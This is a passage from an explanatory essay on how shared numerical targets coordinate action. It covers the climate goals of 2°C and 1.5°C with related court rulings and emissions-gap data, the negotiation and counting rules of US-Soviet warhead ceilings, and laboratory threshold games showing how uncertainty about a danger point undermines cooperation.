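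Companies' commitments were less steady. The Science Based Targets initiative approved targets for thousands of companies. Those that already expected to cut emissions had the most reason to apply, so their later cuts don't show that the scheme had an effect. Banks formed the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in 2021 and promised to align their lending with net zero by 2050. The largest American banks left around the start of 2025, under political pressure at home. The remaining members loosened the 1.5°C requirement and then, in October 2025, closed the alliance.

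### Judges as interpreters of the goal

Courts have gone furthest in turning a collective goal into individual duties. In *Urgenda*, a case brought by a Dutch environmental group, judges ordered the Netherlands to cut its emissions to at least 25% below 1990 levels by 2020, and the country's Supreme Court upheld the order in 2019. The state had argued that Dutch emissions were too small to matter globally, but the court replied that every country has to do its part. It took the 25% from the bottom of a 25–40% range for developed countries, which came from a 2007 IPCC report and which governments had repeated at several climate conferences. Dutch emissions in 2020 were about 25% below the 1990 level, partly because of the pandemic.

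Germany's Constitutional Court used a carbon budget in a 2021 ruling. A government advisory council had calculated that Germany's share of the global budget, by population, was 6.7 Gt from 2020 for a 67% chance of keeping warming to 1.75°C. The court observed that the existing climate law would allow the country to use nearly all of this by 2030. Young people would then face drastic restrictions, so the court ordered parliament to plan beyond 2030. Parliament brought the net-zero date forward from 2050 to 2045. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland, partly because the country had failed to quantify its emissions limits through a carbon budget or something similar.

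A case against Shell shows where this method stops working. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered the company to cut emissions, including those from the fuel it sells, by 45% by 2030. An appeal court overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions, but found no scientific consensus on the percentage required of an individual oil company. No number existed for Shell like the share the judges could cite in *Urgenda*, which governments had already named in public.

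In July 2025, after a campaign led by the Pacific island state of Vanuatu, the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, concluded unanimously that 1.5°C had become the primary temperature goal under the Paris Agreement, because governments had agreed at later conferences to pursue it. The court also found that each government's pledge must be capable of making an adequate contribution to the goal, and that governments must work hard to carry out their pledges. A state that fails in these duties can be legally responsible for the damage. The advisory opinion isn't binding, but national courts can cite it. The opinion also made it harder for governments to retreat from 1.5°C to 2°C while claiming to be within the agreement.

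### The gap between goal and conduct

Every year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) reports the emissions gap, which is the difference between what governments have promised and what the temperature goals require. According to UNEP's summary of the October 2026 report, reprinted by Desdemona Despair as *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), total greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were 58.4 Gt of CO2 equivalent. That was 0.1 Gt less than in 2024, a change far too small to distinguish from measurement error. Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced their emissions by a total of 1.8 Gt, while 124 increased theirs by a total of 7.2 Gt.

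This table compares the cuts that governments have pledged, relative to 2025, with the cuts in UNEP's two scenarios.

| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current pledges, if governments meet them in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Staying below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Exceeding 1.5°C by as little as possible and returning to it by 2100 | 18% | 45% |

The last row describes a new scenario. UNEP used to measure pledges against scenarios in which warming never went more than 0.1°C above 1.5°C, but it now considers those out of reach. In the new scenario, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C, and people then remove about 320 Gt of CO2 from the air over the century to bring the temperature back down. The gap in 2035 is 16 Gt by the new standard and would have been 25 Gt by the old one. Rogelj (2026), who worked on the report, warned that the smaller gap was not a sign of progress, because it had shrunk only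 because the benchmark had worsened. He also noted that the countries on course to meet their pledges had typically set targets much weaker than what current trends would achieve anyway.

UNEP also estimates warming by 2100, which it put at 3–3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. The table's estimates for 2024 and 2025 come from the University of Oxford's *Emissions Gap Report 2025*, and those for 2026 come from Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026).

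| Edition | With current policies | If governments meet their pledges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

Rogelj puts warming at 2.1°C if governments also met all their net-zero targets. That is worse than in the 2025 edition, and he mainly blames policy reversals in the United States, which has left the Paris Agreement. These figures are also probabilistic. Jendrischik (2026), in *Emissions Gap Report 2026*, explains that warming has a 66% chance of staying at or below 2.8°C and a 10% chance of exceeding 3.4°C.

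### How much credit does the goal deserve?

Expected warming has therefore fallen by between a quarter and three-quarters of a degree since 2015, but it is still well above either goal. Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reported that UNEP gives the Paris Agreement a key role in the fall. Nobody can measure that role, because we can't observe what would have happened without the agreement. Some of the fall also isn't real, since a change of method accounted for 0.1°C of the improvement between the 2024 and 2025 editions.

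The change in emissions is easier to see. The Global Carbon Project finds that total CO2 emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% in the decade before. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet two-thirds of the growth in energy demand, and half of the emissions they avoid are in China. UNEP says solar and wind have consistently grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts.

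Cheap technology, rather than a temperature goal, explains a lot of this. The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly a fifth with each doubling of the total number ever made, and it was falling long before 2015. Texas produces more wind power than any other American state, though its leaders oppose the Paris Agreement. Pakistan imported enormous numbers of Chinese panels in 2024 because grid electricity had become expensive.

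But the panels became cheap partly because of climate policy. In 2000, when the European Union had already adopted its 2°C limit, Germany began paying generous prices for solar electricity, which created a market that Chinese factories later expanded to supply. Solar power is roughly the kind of success that Jaeger and Jaeger hoped pioneers would have. Once clean energy is cheaper, the shift to it looks more like a coordination game, in which a shared date such as 2050 helps carmakers, power companies and banks invest on the same assumptions.

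Carbon removal is a useful comparison because there is little reason to pay for most of its newer forms except to meet a climate goal. The Global Carbon Project estimates that these newer methods, which exclude conventional ones such as planting trees, remove about 2 million tonnes a year, equal to less than 30 minutes of fossil emissions. UNEP's route back to 1.5°C relies on removing 320 billion tonnes.

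This suggests that climate policy as a whole deserves a large share of the credit, and that the specific figures of 2°C and 1.5°C deserve a smaller share. The figures clearly shaped net-zero dates and court rulings. But most of the measurable slowdown in emissions growth came where clean technology was cheap or becoming cheap, and the goals alone probably would not have achieved much of it.

### The case for dropping 2°C

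Some critics thought the goal was doing harm. In October 2014 the political scientist David Victor and the physicist Charles Kennel argued in a *Nature* commentary, "Ditch the 2 °C warming goal", that the goal was unachievable in practice. The models that reached it assumed almost immediate global cooperation and the wide use of technologies that hardly existed. They also argued that the goal's main political effect was to let governments pretend to take serious action while doing very little.

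Victor and Kennel also thought temperature was a bad gauge. The surface had warmed very little since 1998, although greenhouse gases had kept accumulating and the oceans had kept absorbing heat. Average temperature was also only loosely connected to anything a government or company could control. They proposed replacing it with "vital signs" such as the concentration of greenhouse gases, the heat content of the oceans and the temperature at high latitudes. Governments could translate a target for concentrations into emissions and then into policies.

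The climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf replied on the blog *RealClimate* that the slow warming since 1998 was a short-term fluctuation and no reason to abandon a long-term limit. He also considered ocean heat a poor basis for policy because it keeps rising for centuries after the surface stops warming, so a government that did everything right would see little result. Knutti and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the following year when they compared temperature with the alternatives.

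Rahmstorf was right about the slowdown. IGCC's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2026* (2026), a briefing based on Forster's work, estimates that human-induced warming reached 1.37°C in 2025 and is increasing by 0.27°C per decade. But it also calls the rate at which the planet accumulates heat the closest thing to "a master gauge of climate change", so Victor and Kennel had a good point about what scientists should monitor.

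However, their indicators would have made worse focal points, because several numbers are harder to rally around than one, as Schelling's tax puzzle suggests. They also wouldn't have solved the problem of control. No single government can set the concentration of CO2 in the air, let alone the temperature of the Arctic, so somebody would still have to divide up the work.

The charge that the goal gave governments cover has held up better. Oliver Geden, a German policy analyst, made a related complaint about scientific advisers in *Nature* in 2015. He wrote that they announced every year that time was running out but 2°C was still possible, and that they kept it possible on paper by adding ever larger amounts of future carbon removal to their models. Governments could therefore miss every deadline without hearing that they had failed. UNEP has partly addressed this complaint with its new benchmark,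 saying outright that it is too late to limit warming to 1.5°C without a substantial overshoot. But returning to 1.5°C after the overshoot depends on the kind of carbon removal Geden was worried about.

In "An actionable climate target" (2016), Geden argued that a temperature limit applies to the whole Earth's climate, for which no single government is accountable. If the world passes 2°C, every government can say that it did its share and the others didn't. He wanted politicians to concentrate on net zero instead, because every country, city and company eventually has to reach it and anyone can see whether a particular one is moving towards it. The net-zero laws that spread after 2018 followed his advice fairly closely, although their target date came from the IPCC's work on 1.5°C.

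Net zero also has a weakness, because the temperature depends on total CO2 emissions and not on the date when they end. If the world cut its emissions in a straight line from 42 Gt a year at the start of 2026 to zero at the start of 2050, it would emit about 500 Gt. If it kept them constant until 2040 and then cut them in a straight line to zero over ten years, it would meet the same deadline but emit about 800 Gt. The additional 300 Gt would add about 0.13°C of warming. Britain's climate law addresses this by capping emissions in every five-year period before the net-zero date, and the government has to set each cap about twelve years in advance.

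## How warhead ceilings were set and counted

Unlike a temperature goal, a ceiling on nuclear weapons applies to named governments and to things they own, so each government can tell from the number what it has to do. But two countries with very different forces first have to find a number that both can accept, and then agree on what counts toward it.

Between 1972 and 2010 the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, negotiated a series of limits on their strategic weapons, the long-range weapons that each could use against the other's homeland. The three main kinds are land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) and heavy bombers. A launcher is the silo, truck or submarine tube that fires a missile, though negotiators often counted bombers as launchers too.

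### A freeze, then a demand for equality

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles. The five-year Interim Agreement froze missile launchers at the number each side had already built or was building. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes it as a holding action that gave the two sides time to negotiate something better.

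The freeze allowed the Soviet Union more launchers than the United States. According to Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, the United States could keep about 1,050 ICBM launchers and 656 submarine launchers, while the Soviet Union could keep 1,618 and 740. Either side could add submarine launchers by scrapping the same number of older launchers, so the totals stayed at about 1,710 for the United States and 2,360 for the Soviet Union.

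Whatever is already in use makes a natural focal point, and a freeze spared the negotiators from having to define equivalence between the two forces. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* explains that the forces differed so much that it was hard to equate one weapon with another or to define overall equivalence. President Nixon's officials could accept the Soviet lead because the agreement left out bombers, where the United States was stronger, and because American engineers were ahead in fitting one missile with several warheads that could hit separate targets (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs). Congress was also reluctant to pay for new nuclear programmes, so the United States wasn't going to build many more launchers anyway.

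Senator Henry Jackson of Washington rejected this reasoning. "Technology cannot substitute for numbers", he said in debate (Congressional Record, 1972). He wanted the next treaty to allow both countries equal numbers of launchers, and he said the comparison should also account for throw-weight, the load a missile can lift (Arms Control Wonk, 2009). The Senate approved the Interim Agreement with an amendment by Jackson demanding equality in the next treaty.

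### Equal totals at Vladivostok

Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, met the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev near Vladivostok in November 1974. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* shows how they agreed on equal numbers, even though the American side saw military advantages in unequal ones.

They began with a proposal that gave the Soviet Union 2,400 missile launchers and bombers and limited the United States to 2,200 until the end of 1983. In return, the United States would have more missiles with MIRVs. Brezhnev asked whether both differences could last for the whole agreement. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, replied that he would personally prefer this on strategic grounds, since the last 200 American weapons "would not be very good systems". Ford agreed on the substance but said he couldn't win support for it at home, where Congress and the public insisted on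 equal final figures. After more argument, Brezhnev offered 2,400 launchers and bombers for each side, of which 1,320 could be missiles with MIRVs. He pointed out that both governments would find this easy to explain to their people.

In a passage from his memoirs that the Ford Library reproduces, Ford recalled that the defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs of Staff urged him to hold out for equal numbers but warned that the Soviets would probably never agree.

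Parity, or equal levels, was a focal point mainly because of people outside the negotiations. A senator could attack unequal ceilings of 2,200 and 2,400 in one sentence, while the president would have needed several minutes to explain MIRVs and ageing bombers in reply. In Schelling's account, negotiators ask each other "If not here, where?", but Ford mainly had to answer that question in Washington.

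The negotiators also chose a simple measure over a more accurate one. When Ford suggested basing the limit on throw-weight, in which the Soviet Union led, Brezhnev said they had tried that and nothing had come of it. Agreeing on equal ceilings still left open how high they should be. The two leaders chose the higher of the two figures already under discussion, so Kissinger expected the United States to fill the last places under its ceiling by keeping old B-52 bombers and Polaris submarines that it might otherwise have retired.

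Negotiators took almost five more years to turn these figures into SALT II, which Brezhnev and President Carter signed in 1979. The treaty would have lowered the ceiling from 2,400 to 2,250 by the end of 1981. It kept the 1,320 limit but applied it to bombers with long-range cruise missiles as well as to missiles with MIRVs.

### Counting what satellites can see

Both SALT agreements limited launchers because each side could check them without the other's help. A missile silo is a large concrete hole that takes months to build, and satellites can photograph the work, as well as submarines in a shipyard and bombers at an air base. Satellites are still useful for this purpose. *The 700 Club* (Lewis 2026) proposes a new limit on missiles and bombers that would need no inspections, because each side could count them by satellite.

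Satellites can't see how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. At Vladivostok, Brezhnev remarked that nobody could count the warheads on missiles with MIRVs. Kissinger replied that it didn't matter, because a missile with several warheads would count as one, whether it carried three or 23. "We are not counting warheads, only missiles", he said. A convention like this about what counts towards a limit, and for how much, is called a counting rule. Even silos caused some trouble. Brezhnev complained that the Americans had covered theirs with netting, which Kissinger had once said was there to protect drying cement.

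But the ceilings allowed both governments to put more warheads on each missile, and they did. By 1991, each side had more than 10,000 warheads on its strategic forces, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020).

### Two ways to halve an arsenal

The next treaty, START I, limited warheads as well as launchers. By 1985 both governments were proposing to cut strategic forces by about half, and the Soviet side had suggested a limit of 6,000 "nuclear charges". Time's *Reagan Makes a New Offer* reported that the American side adopted the number but counted fewer types of weapons, including only the warheads on ballistic and cruise missiles. The two governments could therefore use the same figure in public for different sets of weapons.

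The two sides resolved much of this at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, where Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, negotiated through the night with the American Paul Nitze. According to the Soviet record, *Soviet-American High Level Meeting, Reykjavik, 11-12 October 1986* (1986), Akhromeyev proposed that each side halve every type of weapon. Nitze refused and proposed equal ceilings of 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads.

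Like the rules for dividing a carbon budget, the two proposals favoured different countries. Equal percentage cuts would have preserved each side's existing leads, including the large Soviet lead in land-based missiles, while equal ceilings would remove them. The two sides agreed on equal ceilings, and Nikolai Sokov's *Reykjavik Summit* lists the limits of 6,000 and 1,600 among the summit's practical achievements. The halving rule still applied to the largest Soviet missiles, which the American side feared most. They were limited to 1,540 warheads, exactly half the number they had carried.

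Bombers were another obstacle, because the United States had more of them and didn't want to count every bomb. In an oral history published by the Army Corps of Engineers, the American negotiator Edward Rowny recalled that Akhromeyev himself proposed the solution, which was to count a bomber carrying only bombs as one weapon, however many it carried. The negotiators then spent hours on sea-launched cruise missiles without agreeing how to verify a limit on them. The summit ended without a deal because the two leaders disagreed about missile defence, and the two sides didn't settle how to count bombers with cruise missiles until 1990, according to Sokov.

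START I, which the US and Soviet presidents signed in 1991, allowed each side 6,000 "accountable" warheads, a count that could differ from the number actually deployed. For missiles, officials counted launchers, assumed that each held a missile, and multiplied by a fixed number for that type, usually the most warheads the country had ever tested on it. This method could overcount. When the US Navy converted four submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles, it left their missile compartments in place, so they still counted as having 768 nuclear warheads (4 submarines × 24 missiles × 8 warheads) when they had none. The rules for bombers could undercount. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as 10 warheads, though it could carry 20.

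Matthew Bunn (1990), in *Arms Control's Enduring Worth*, estimated that after exclusions and counting rules, the advertised 50% cut would be closer to 10–20%. But he noted that the cut in Soviet missile warheads, the most worrying part of the Soviet arsenal, would still be 50%.

### From 6,000 to 1,550

The next ceiling, set by the Moscow Treaty of 2002, was a range of 1,700–2,200 deployed strategic warheads. The United States had already chosen this range for itself, so bargaining had little effect on it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010) quotes Colin Powell, then secretary of state, telling senators that President Bush had told President Putin the United States knew what it needed and was going to that level, and Russia could do whatever it liked. A number that one side will adopt regardless of what the other does doesn't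 coordinate their choices. The treaty also didn't define a deployed warhead. The United States counted bombs and cruise missiles stored at its bomber bases, while Russia didn't count bomber weapons.

In July 2009 Presidents Obama and Medvedev announced that a new treaty would limit each country to somewhere between 1,500 and 1,675 warheads and between 500 and 1,100 missiles and bombers. The warhead range was narrow, which suggests that the two militaries already wanted about the same number. The range for missiles and bombers was wide because their forces differed. The United States had more missiles than Russia and kept many of them partly empty, with spare warheads in storage that could be loaded later. Hans Kristensen (2010), who tracks nuclear forces for the Federation of American Scientists, wrote that the United States resisted any limit low enough to remove this option.

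New START, signed in April 2010, allowed 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. A further ceiling of 800 included empty launchers, so that neither side could keep hundreds of them ready to reload. None of these numbers was an obvious choice, but a number already in a treaty has the advantage of precedent. Proposals made since New START expired have repeatedly used 1,550 and 700.

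| Agreement | Main limits | What the numbers mostly followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | about 1,710 missile launchers (US), about 2,360 (USSR) | existing forces |
| Vladivostok accord, 1974 | 2,400 launchers and bombers each, including 1,320 missiles with MIRVs | equality |
| SALT II, 1979 | 2,400 each, falling to 2,250 | equality, then a small cut |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 accountable warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers each | equality and a round number, at about half of existing forces |
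| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | 1,700–2,200 deployed warheads each | military need, as the US judged it |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, each | equality, at a level between the two sides' military needs |

Every agreement after 1972 set the same limits for both sides, even though their forces never matched. Agreement on how high those limits should be was much less stable, and the reasons for the chosen level changed from one treaty to the next.

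The Moscow Treaty's range also let people report different percentages for the same cut. The White House measured New START's reduction from the top of the range, 2,200 warheads, and got 30%. New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* measured it from the bottom, 1,700, and got less than 9%.

### One bomber, several totals

An official photograph of a B-52 at Barksdale Air Base in Louisiana shows the nuclear weapons it can carry at once. History News Network's *Arms Control May Be Different on Paper and on the Ground* lists them as 14 cruise missiles and six bombs, which makes 20. This is how that bomber would count under each set of rules:

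| Rules | What the B-52 counts as |
| --- | --- |
| SALT II | 1 launcher, with no count of warheads |
| START I | 10 warheads |
| Moscow Treaty, American definition | up to 20 warheads, depending on how many are stored at its base |
| Moscow Treaty, Russian definition | 0 warheads |
| New START | 1 warhead |

The effect on a whole force can be large. Suppose a country has 400 ICBMs with one warhead each, 240 SLBMs with 1,090 warheads in total, and 60 bombers like the one in the photograph.

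- The New START total is 400 + 1,090 + (60 × 1) = 1,550.
- The full load is 400 + 1,090 + (60 × 20) = 2,690.

The country is exactly at the limit for both warheads and deployed missiles and bombers, but it could deliver 1,140 more warheads than the treaty total. Real bomber forces have fewer weapons available than this example assumes. Kristensen estimated that in 2010 the United States deployed about 2,100 strategic warheads, which would count as about 1,650 under New START, and that Russia deployed about 2,600, which would count as about 1,740. He pointed out that the two countries could deploy more warheads under New START than the Moscow Treaty would have permitted.

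The United States and Russia agreed to count each bomber as one warhead. Neither country keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day, so an inspector who looked inside would find none. American negotiators wanted to count the weapons stored at bomber bases, but Russia refused to let inspectors into the bunkers. The two sides therefore needed an arbitrary number. Kristensen called the result a "fake" counting rule and asked why they hadn't chosen 10 or 12.

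Brezhnev had raised the same objection in 1974, when the Americans wanted to count a bomber as a single unit whatever it carried. He told Ford that if there are six bottles on the table, nobody can claim to see only one.

A decent argument for the low number is that bombers are poorly suited to a surprise attack, because they take hours to reach their targets and their commanders can recall them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that American policy had favoured lenient treatment of bombers for some 40 years for this reason. Undercounting these less dangerous weapons encourages countries to keep them instead of missiles, which may justify some inaccuracy in the total.

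Counting rules also change behaviour. The US Air Force moved many weapons from bomber bases to central storage because the American definition under the Moscow Treaty covered weapons stored at those bases. It had no reason to do this under New START. A ceiling means very little without counting rules. After New START expired, the two governments reportedly kept to its numbers informally, but Lewis and Stein (2026) observed in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that each could now decide for itself what counted as a deployed weapon.

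### What the ceilings organised

Military planners designed forces to fit the treaty limits. To comply with New START, the US Navy disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its ballistic missile submarines, and the Air Force prepared to fill empty silos with gravel. The ceiling of 1,550 warheads required the United States to reduce its count but allowed Russia to increase its own. Kristensen reported in *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* that Russia was already below 1,550 at the first exchange of figures. Four and a half years later, the American count had fallen by 263 and the Russian count had risen by 111, according to Kristensen's *US Drops Below New START Warhead Limit For The First Time*.

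New START also let the two governments check each other's warhead counts. They exchanged figures every six months and notified each other when missiles moved. Up to ten times a year, each could send inspectors to a base where the other kept deployed missiles or bombers. The hosts first handed over a list of how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile and checked its warhead count against the list.

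Even when inspectors check only one missile at a time, their chance of catching a cheat grows with each inspection. Suppose 5% of a country's missiles secretly carried extra warheads and inspectors chose ten missiles a year at random from the whole force. The chance of finding at least one violation would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, in the first year, and about 92% over five years. A country that cheated on only a few missiles would probably escape notice, but it would gain very little.

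A ceiling could influence governments without being legally in force. The Senate never voted on SALT II, because Carter asked it to set the treaty aside after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, but he said he would not undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. Kissinger called this "the strange course of observing but not ratifying SALT II" in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*. In 1985 Reagan ordered the Navy to dismantle an old missile submarine so that a new one would not put the country over a SALT II limit. He dropped the policy in May 1986, citing Soviet violations, and that November the Air Force exceeded the limit of 1,320 by equipping one more B-52 with cruise missiles.

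This is weaker evidence that the ceiling itself influenced the two countries than it first appears. The Soviet Union had about 2,500 launchers and bombers in 1979 and never cut them to 2,250, as the treaty would have required, so both countries were mostly keeping to levels that suited them. Bunn adds that abandoning SALT II did Reagan only moderate political damage, whereas he found it politically impossible to undo the ABM Treaty, which the Senate had approved.

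### The freeze movement

Campaigners wanted something simpler than the SALT limits. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, called on the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. Up to a million people attended a rally in New York in June 1982, many to support a freeze. That year voters approved freeze proposals in nearly every state that held a referendum on one. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution for a freeze in 1983, but the Senate rejected it.

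"Stop where you are" is an excellent focal point because it needs no figures, applies equally to both sides, and can be understood by voters without technical knowledge. Negotiators had used the same rule for launchers in 1972, but the freeze campaign's version was much harder to verify because it also covered production, which takes place inside factories. The Reagan administration also argued that a freeze would favor the Soviets by locking in their advantages in large missiles and in missiles aimed at Europe.

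Neither government froze its arsenal, but the movement probably did affect policy. Cameron writes that protests in America and Western Europe helped push Reagan towards greater engagement with the Soviet leadership, and Kissinger argued in his essay for Time that democratic leaders could no longer govern without showing a devotion to peace. The effect of this pressure is difficult to separate from that of Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985 and wanted deep cuts for his own reasons.

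### Schelling's objection to counting

Schelling, whose theory explains much of why these numbers stuck, thought they had become a distraction. He made the case in "What Went Wrong with Arms Control?" (*Foreign Affairs*, winter 1985–86), which Michael Krepon quotes at length in a 2013 Arms Control Wonk piece of the same title. Schelling complained of "the shift of interest from the character of weapons to their numbers" and called the negotiations on offensive weapons "mostly mindless". He wrote that nobody had ever given a convincing reason for preferring smaller numbers, apart from saving money.

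Schelling had set out his own standard for arms control in a 1961 book with Morton Halperin. In the Stimson Center's summary, they held that arms control should help to avoid a war that neither side wants, reduce the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limit the violence if war comes. Schelling therefore wanted weapons that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate, but were no good for striking first. A country with such weapons has no reason to rush in a crisis. He admired the ABM Treaty because it left both sides open to retaliation.

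Schelling had already shown in *The Strategy of Conflict* that lower equal ceilings can be more dangerous than higher ones. Suppose a country can deter a first strike only if at least 100 of its missiles would survive, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. One shot at every missile leaves half of them, two shots leave a quarter, and so on. To reduce N missiles to 100, the attacker must therefore fire about N × log₂(N/100) missiles.

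The first three rows of this table are Schelling's example. The last row applies the same formula to missiles with ten warheads each, so the defender needs only ten surviving missiles to deliver 100 warheads.

| Missiles on each side | Warheads on each missile | Warheads needed for the attack | Attacker's missiles needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 out of 200 |
| 400 | 1 | 800 | 800, but it has only 400 |
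| 800 | 1 | 2,400 | 2,400, but it has only 800 |
| 400 | 10 | about 2,130 | about 213 out of 400 |

With single warheads, 400 missiles each is safer than 200 each, because neither side has enough to attack successfully. With ten warheads per missile and the same ceiling of 400 launchers, either side could disarm the other and have 187 missiles left over. Real forces were never this vulnerable, since both countries kept many missiles on submarines that an attacker couldn't find. But the example shows how SALT could keep launchers equal while MIRVs made a first strike more tempting.

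Krepon blames laboratories, armed services and missile manufacturers with a stake in new weapons for the neglect of Schelling's advice. Cameron gives the less cynical explanation that American leaders believed they needed a technological lead to convince allies such as West Germany that the United States would still defend them. Without that confidence, some allies might have built their own nuclear weapons.

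Defenders of ceilings usually cite predictability. Governments that don't know what a rival will have in ten years tend to plan for the worst, and the rival then does the same. Bunn argued that specific limits and detailed verification make it easier to confirm reductions, detect a reversal in time to respond, and forecast the other side's forces. According to the Congressional Research Service, General John Hyten, a former head of the US nuclear command, valued New START for similar reasons. Krepon agreed with much of Schelling's criticism but thought that numbers still mattered, because people can use them to judge whether countries are heading in a saner or a more dangerous direction.

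Most of this predictability came from the definitions, data exchanges and inspections, and less from the specific number 1,550. But without a limit to check, governments would hardly have agreed to let foreign officers look inside their missiles. Schelling's criticism fits SALT much better than it fits START I, which halved the number of warheads on the Soviet missiles best suited to a first strike and counted bombers leniently. New START kept the lenient rule for bombers but dropped the separate limits on particular missile types, partly because the United States wanted to choose its own mix of forces.

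## Why uncertainty about the danger point weakens cooperation

A warhead ceiling can work even if nobody knows how many warheads would be too many, because each government watches the other and can respond to a breach. Climate negotiators have relied more on fear of climate disaster itself. If every government believes that disaster lies just beyond 2°C, each has its own reason to help keep warming below that level. Laboratory games show that the effect of this kind of fear on cooperation depends heavily on whether the players know where the danger point is.

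### A shared target of €120

In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues devised a game that later researchers have often copied. As Hurlstone and colleagues describe it in their review, six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account and then sees what the others put in. Players can't talk to each other, and they never get their contributions back. If the account holds at least €120 at the end, they keep the money they have left. If the account falls short, they have a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing all of that money, depending on which group they are in.

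An equal share of the target is €20, or €2 a round. The two middle columns of this table follow from the rules, and the last column gives the results.

| Chance of loss if the group misses €120 | Average earnings if nobody gives anything | Earnings if everybody gives €20 | Groups that reached €120 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 50% |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 10% |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0% |

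At a 10% risk, the groups had no good reason to pay. At 50%, they would do equally well on average whether they paid or not. Only the groups facing a 90% risk clearly stood to gain from paying, and half of them narrowly failed. A near miss is the worst result, because the players pay almost the full amount and then probably lose what they have left.

Players struggled partly because they couldn't make plans. In a 2011 version of the game by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues with a 50% risk, letting players announce what they intended to give raised the success rate from 50% to 70%. In groups where the computer had made half the players pay more in the opening rounds, the rate rose from 20% to 60%.

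### When nobody knows where the line is

Everyone in these games knew that the target was €120. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg asked what happens when the players don't know the target. In a simplified version of their argument, ten parties can avoid a danger point by contributing 100 units of effort in total. A party gives up 1 for each unit it contributes, and every party loses 20 if the total falls short.

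Suppose ten parties all know that they must give 100 units in total to avoid a loss of 20 each. If nine of them give 10 units each, the tenth can avoid its loss by giving 10, so it does. If the other nine give nothing, the tenth would have to give all 100 units alone, which is more than it would lose, so it gives nothing either. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the parties are in a coordination game, and an equal share of 10 is the obvious focal point.

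Now suppose the danger point is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 and 150. Within that range, each extra unit lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. This reduces the giver's expected loss by 0.2 (1% of 20), less than the 1 unit it gives up. The ten parties together save 2, so the group does best by giving 150 units and removing the risk. But if everyone were giving 15, any one party could stop, save 15, and raise its own expected loss by only 3. The others have the same incentive, so the total falls. Once it is below 50, disaster is certain and small contributions achieve nothing, so each party loses 20 when they could all have avoided disaster by giving 15 each.

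This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises from uncertainty about where the danger point is, not from the chance that it is closer than people thought. If everybody knew that avoiding disaster took 150 units, the worst case in the range, cooperation could hold, because giving up 15 to avoid losing 20 would still be worthwhile.

If the range is w units wide, contributing one more unit saves the contributor 20/w. That exceeds the cost of 1 only when the range is narrower than 20 units.

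| Possible danger point | Width of range | What one more unit saves its giver | Does cooperation hold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95–105 | 10 | 2.0 | Yes, if the others cooperate |
| 90–110 | 20 | 1.0 | On the dividing line |
| 80–120 | 40 | 0.5 | No |
| 50–150 | 100 | 0.2 | No |

Uncertainty about how bad crossing the danger point would be still leaves each party a reason to contribute. Suppose the parties know that the danger point is 100 but think the loss could be anything from 10 to 30. The average loss is still 20, so a party whose 10 units complete the total still saves 20 on average. The incentive remains because the expected loss still changes sharply at 100.

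### Which kind of uncertainty does the damage?

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested both kinds of uncertainty on 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten poker chips for the group at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Each chip bought by anyone paid every player €0.05, which represented the benefit of slowing gradual climate change, although the instructions never mentioned climate. If the group bought too few chips, every player lost €15. Players first made nonbinding proposals for the group's total and nonbinding pledges of their own, then decided once how many chips to buy.

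In the basic version, the group needed 150 chips. In other versions, the number needed was somewhere between 100 and 200, or the loss was somewhere between €10 and €20, or both. A spinning wheel on the players' screens determined the unknown values at the end. As in the worked example, when the danger point was somewhere between 100 and 200, an expensive chip cost €1 and was worth €0.20 to its buyer.

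| What players didn't know | Average total proposed | Average total contributed | Groups that made themselves safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
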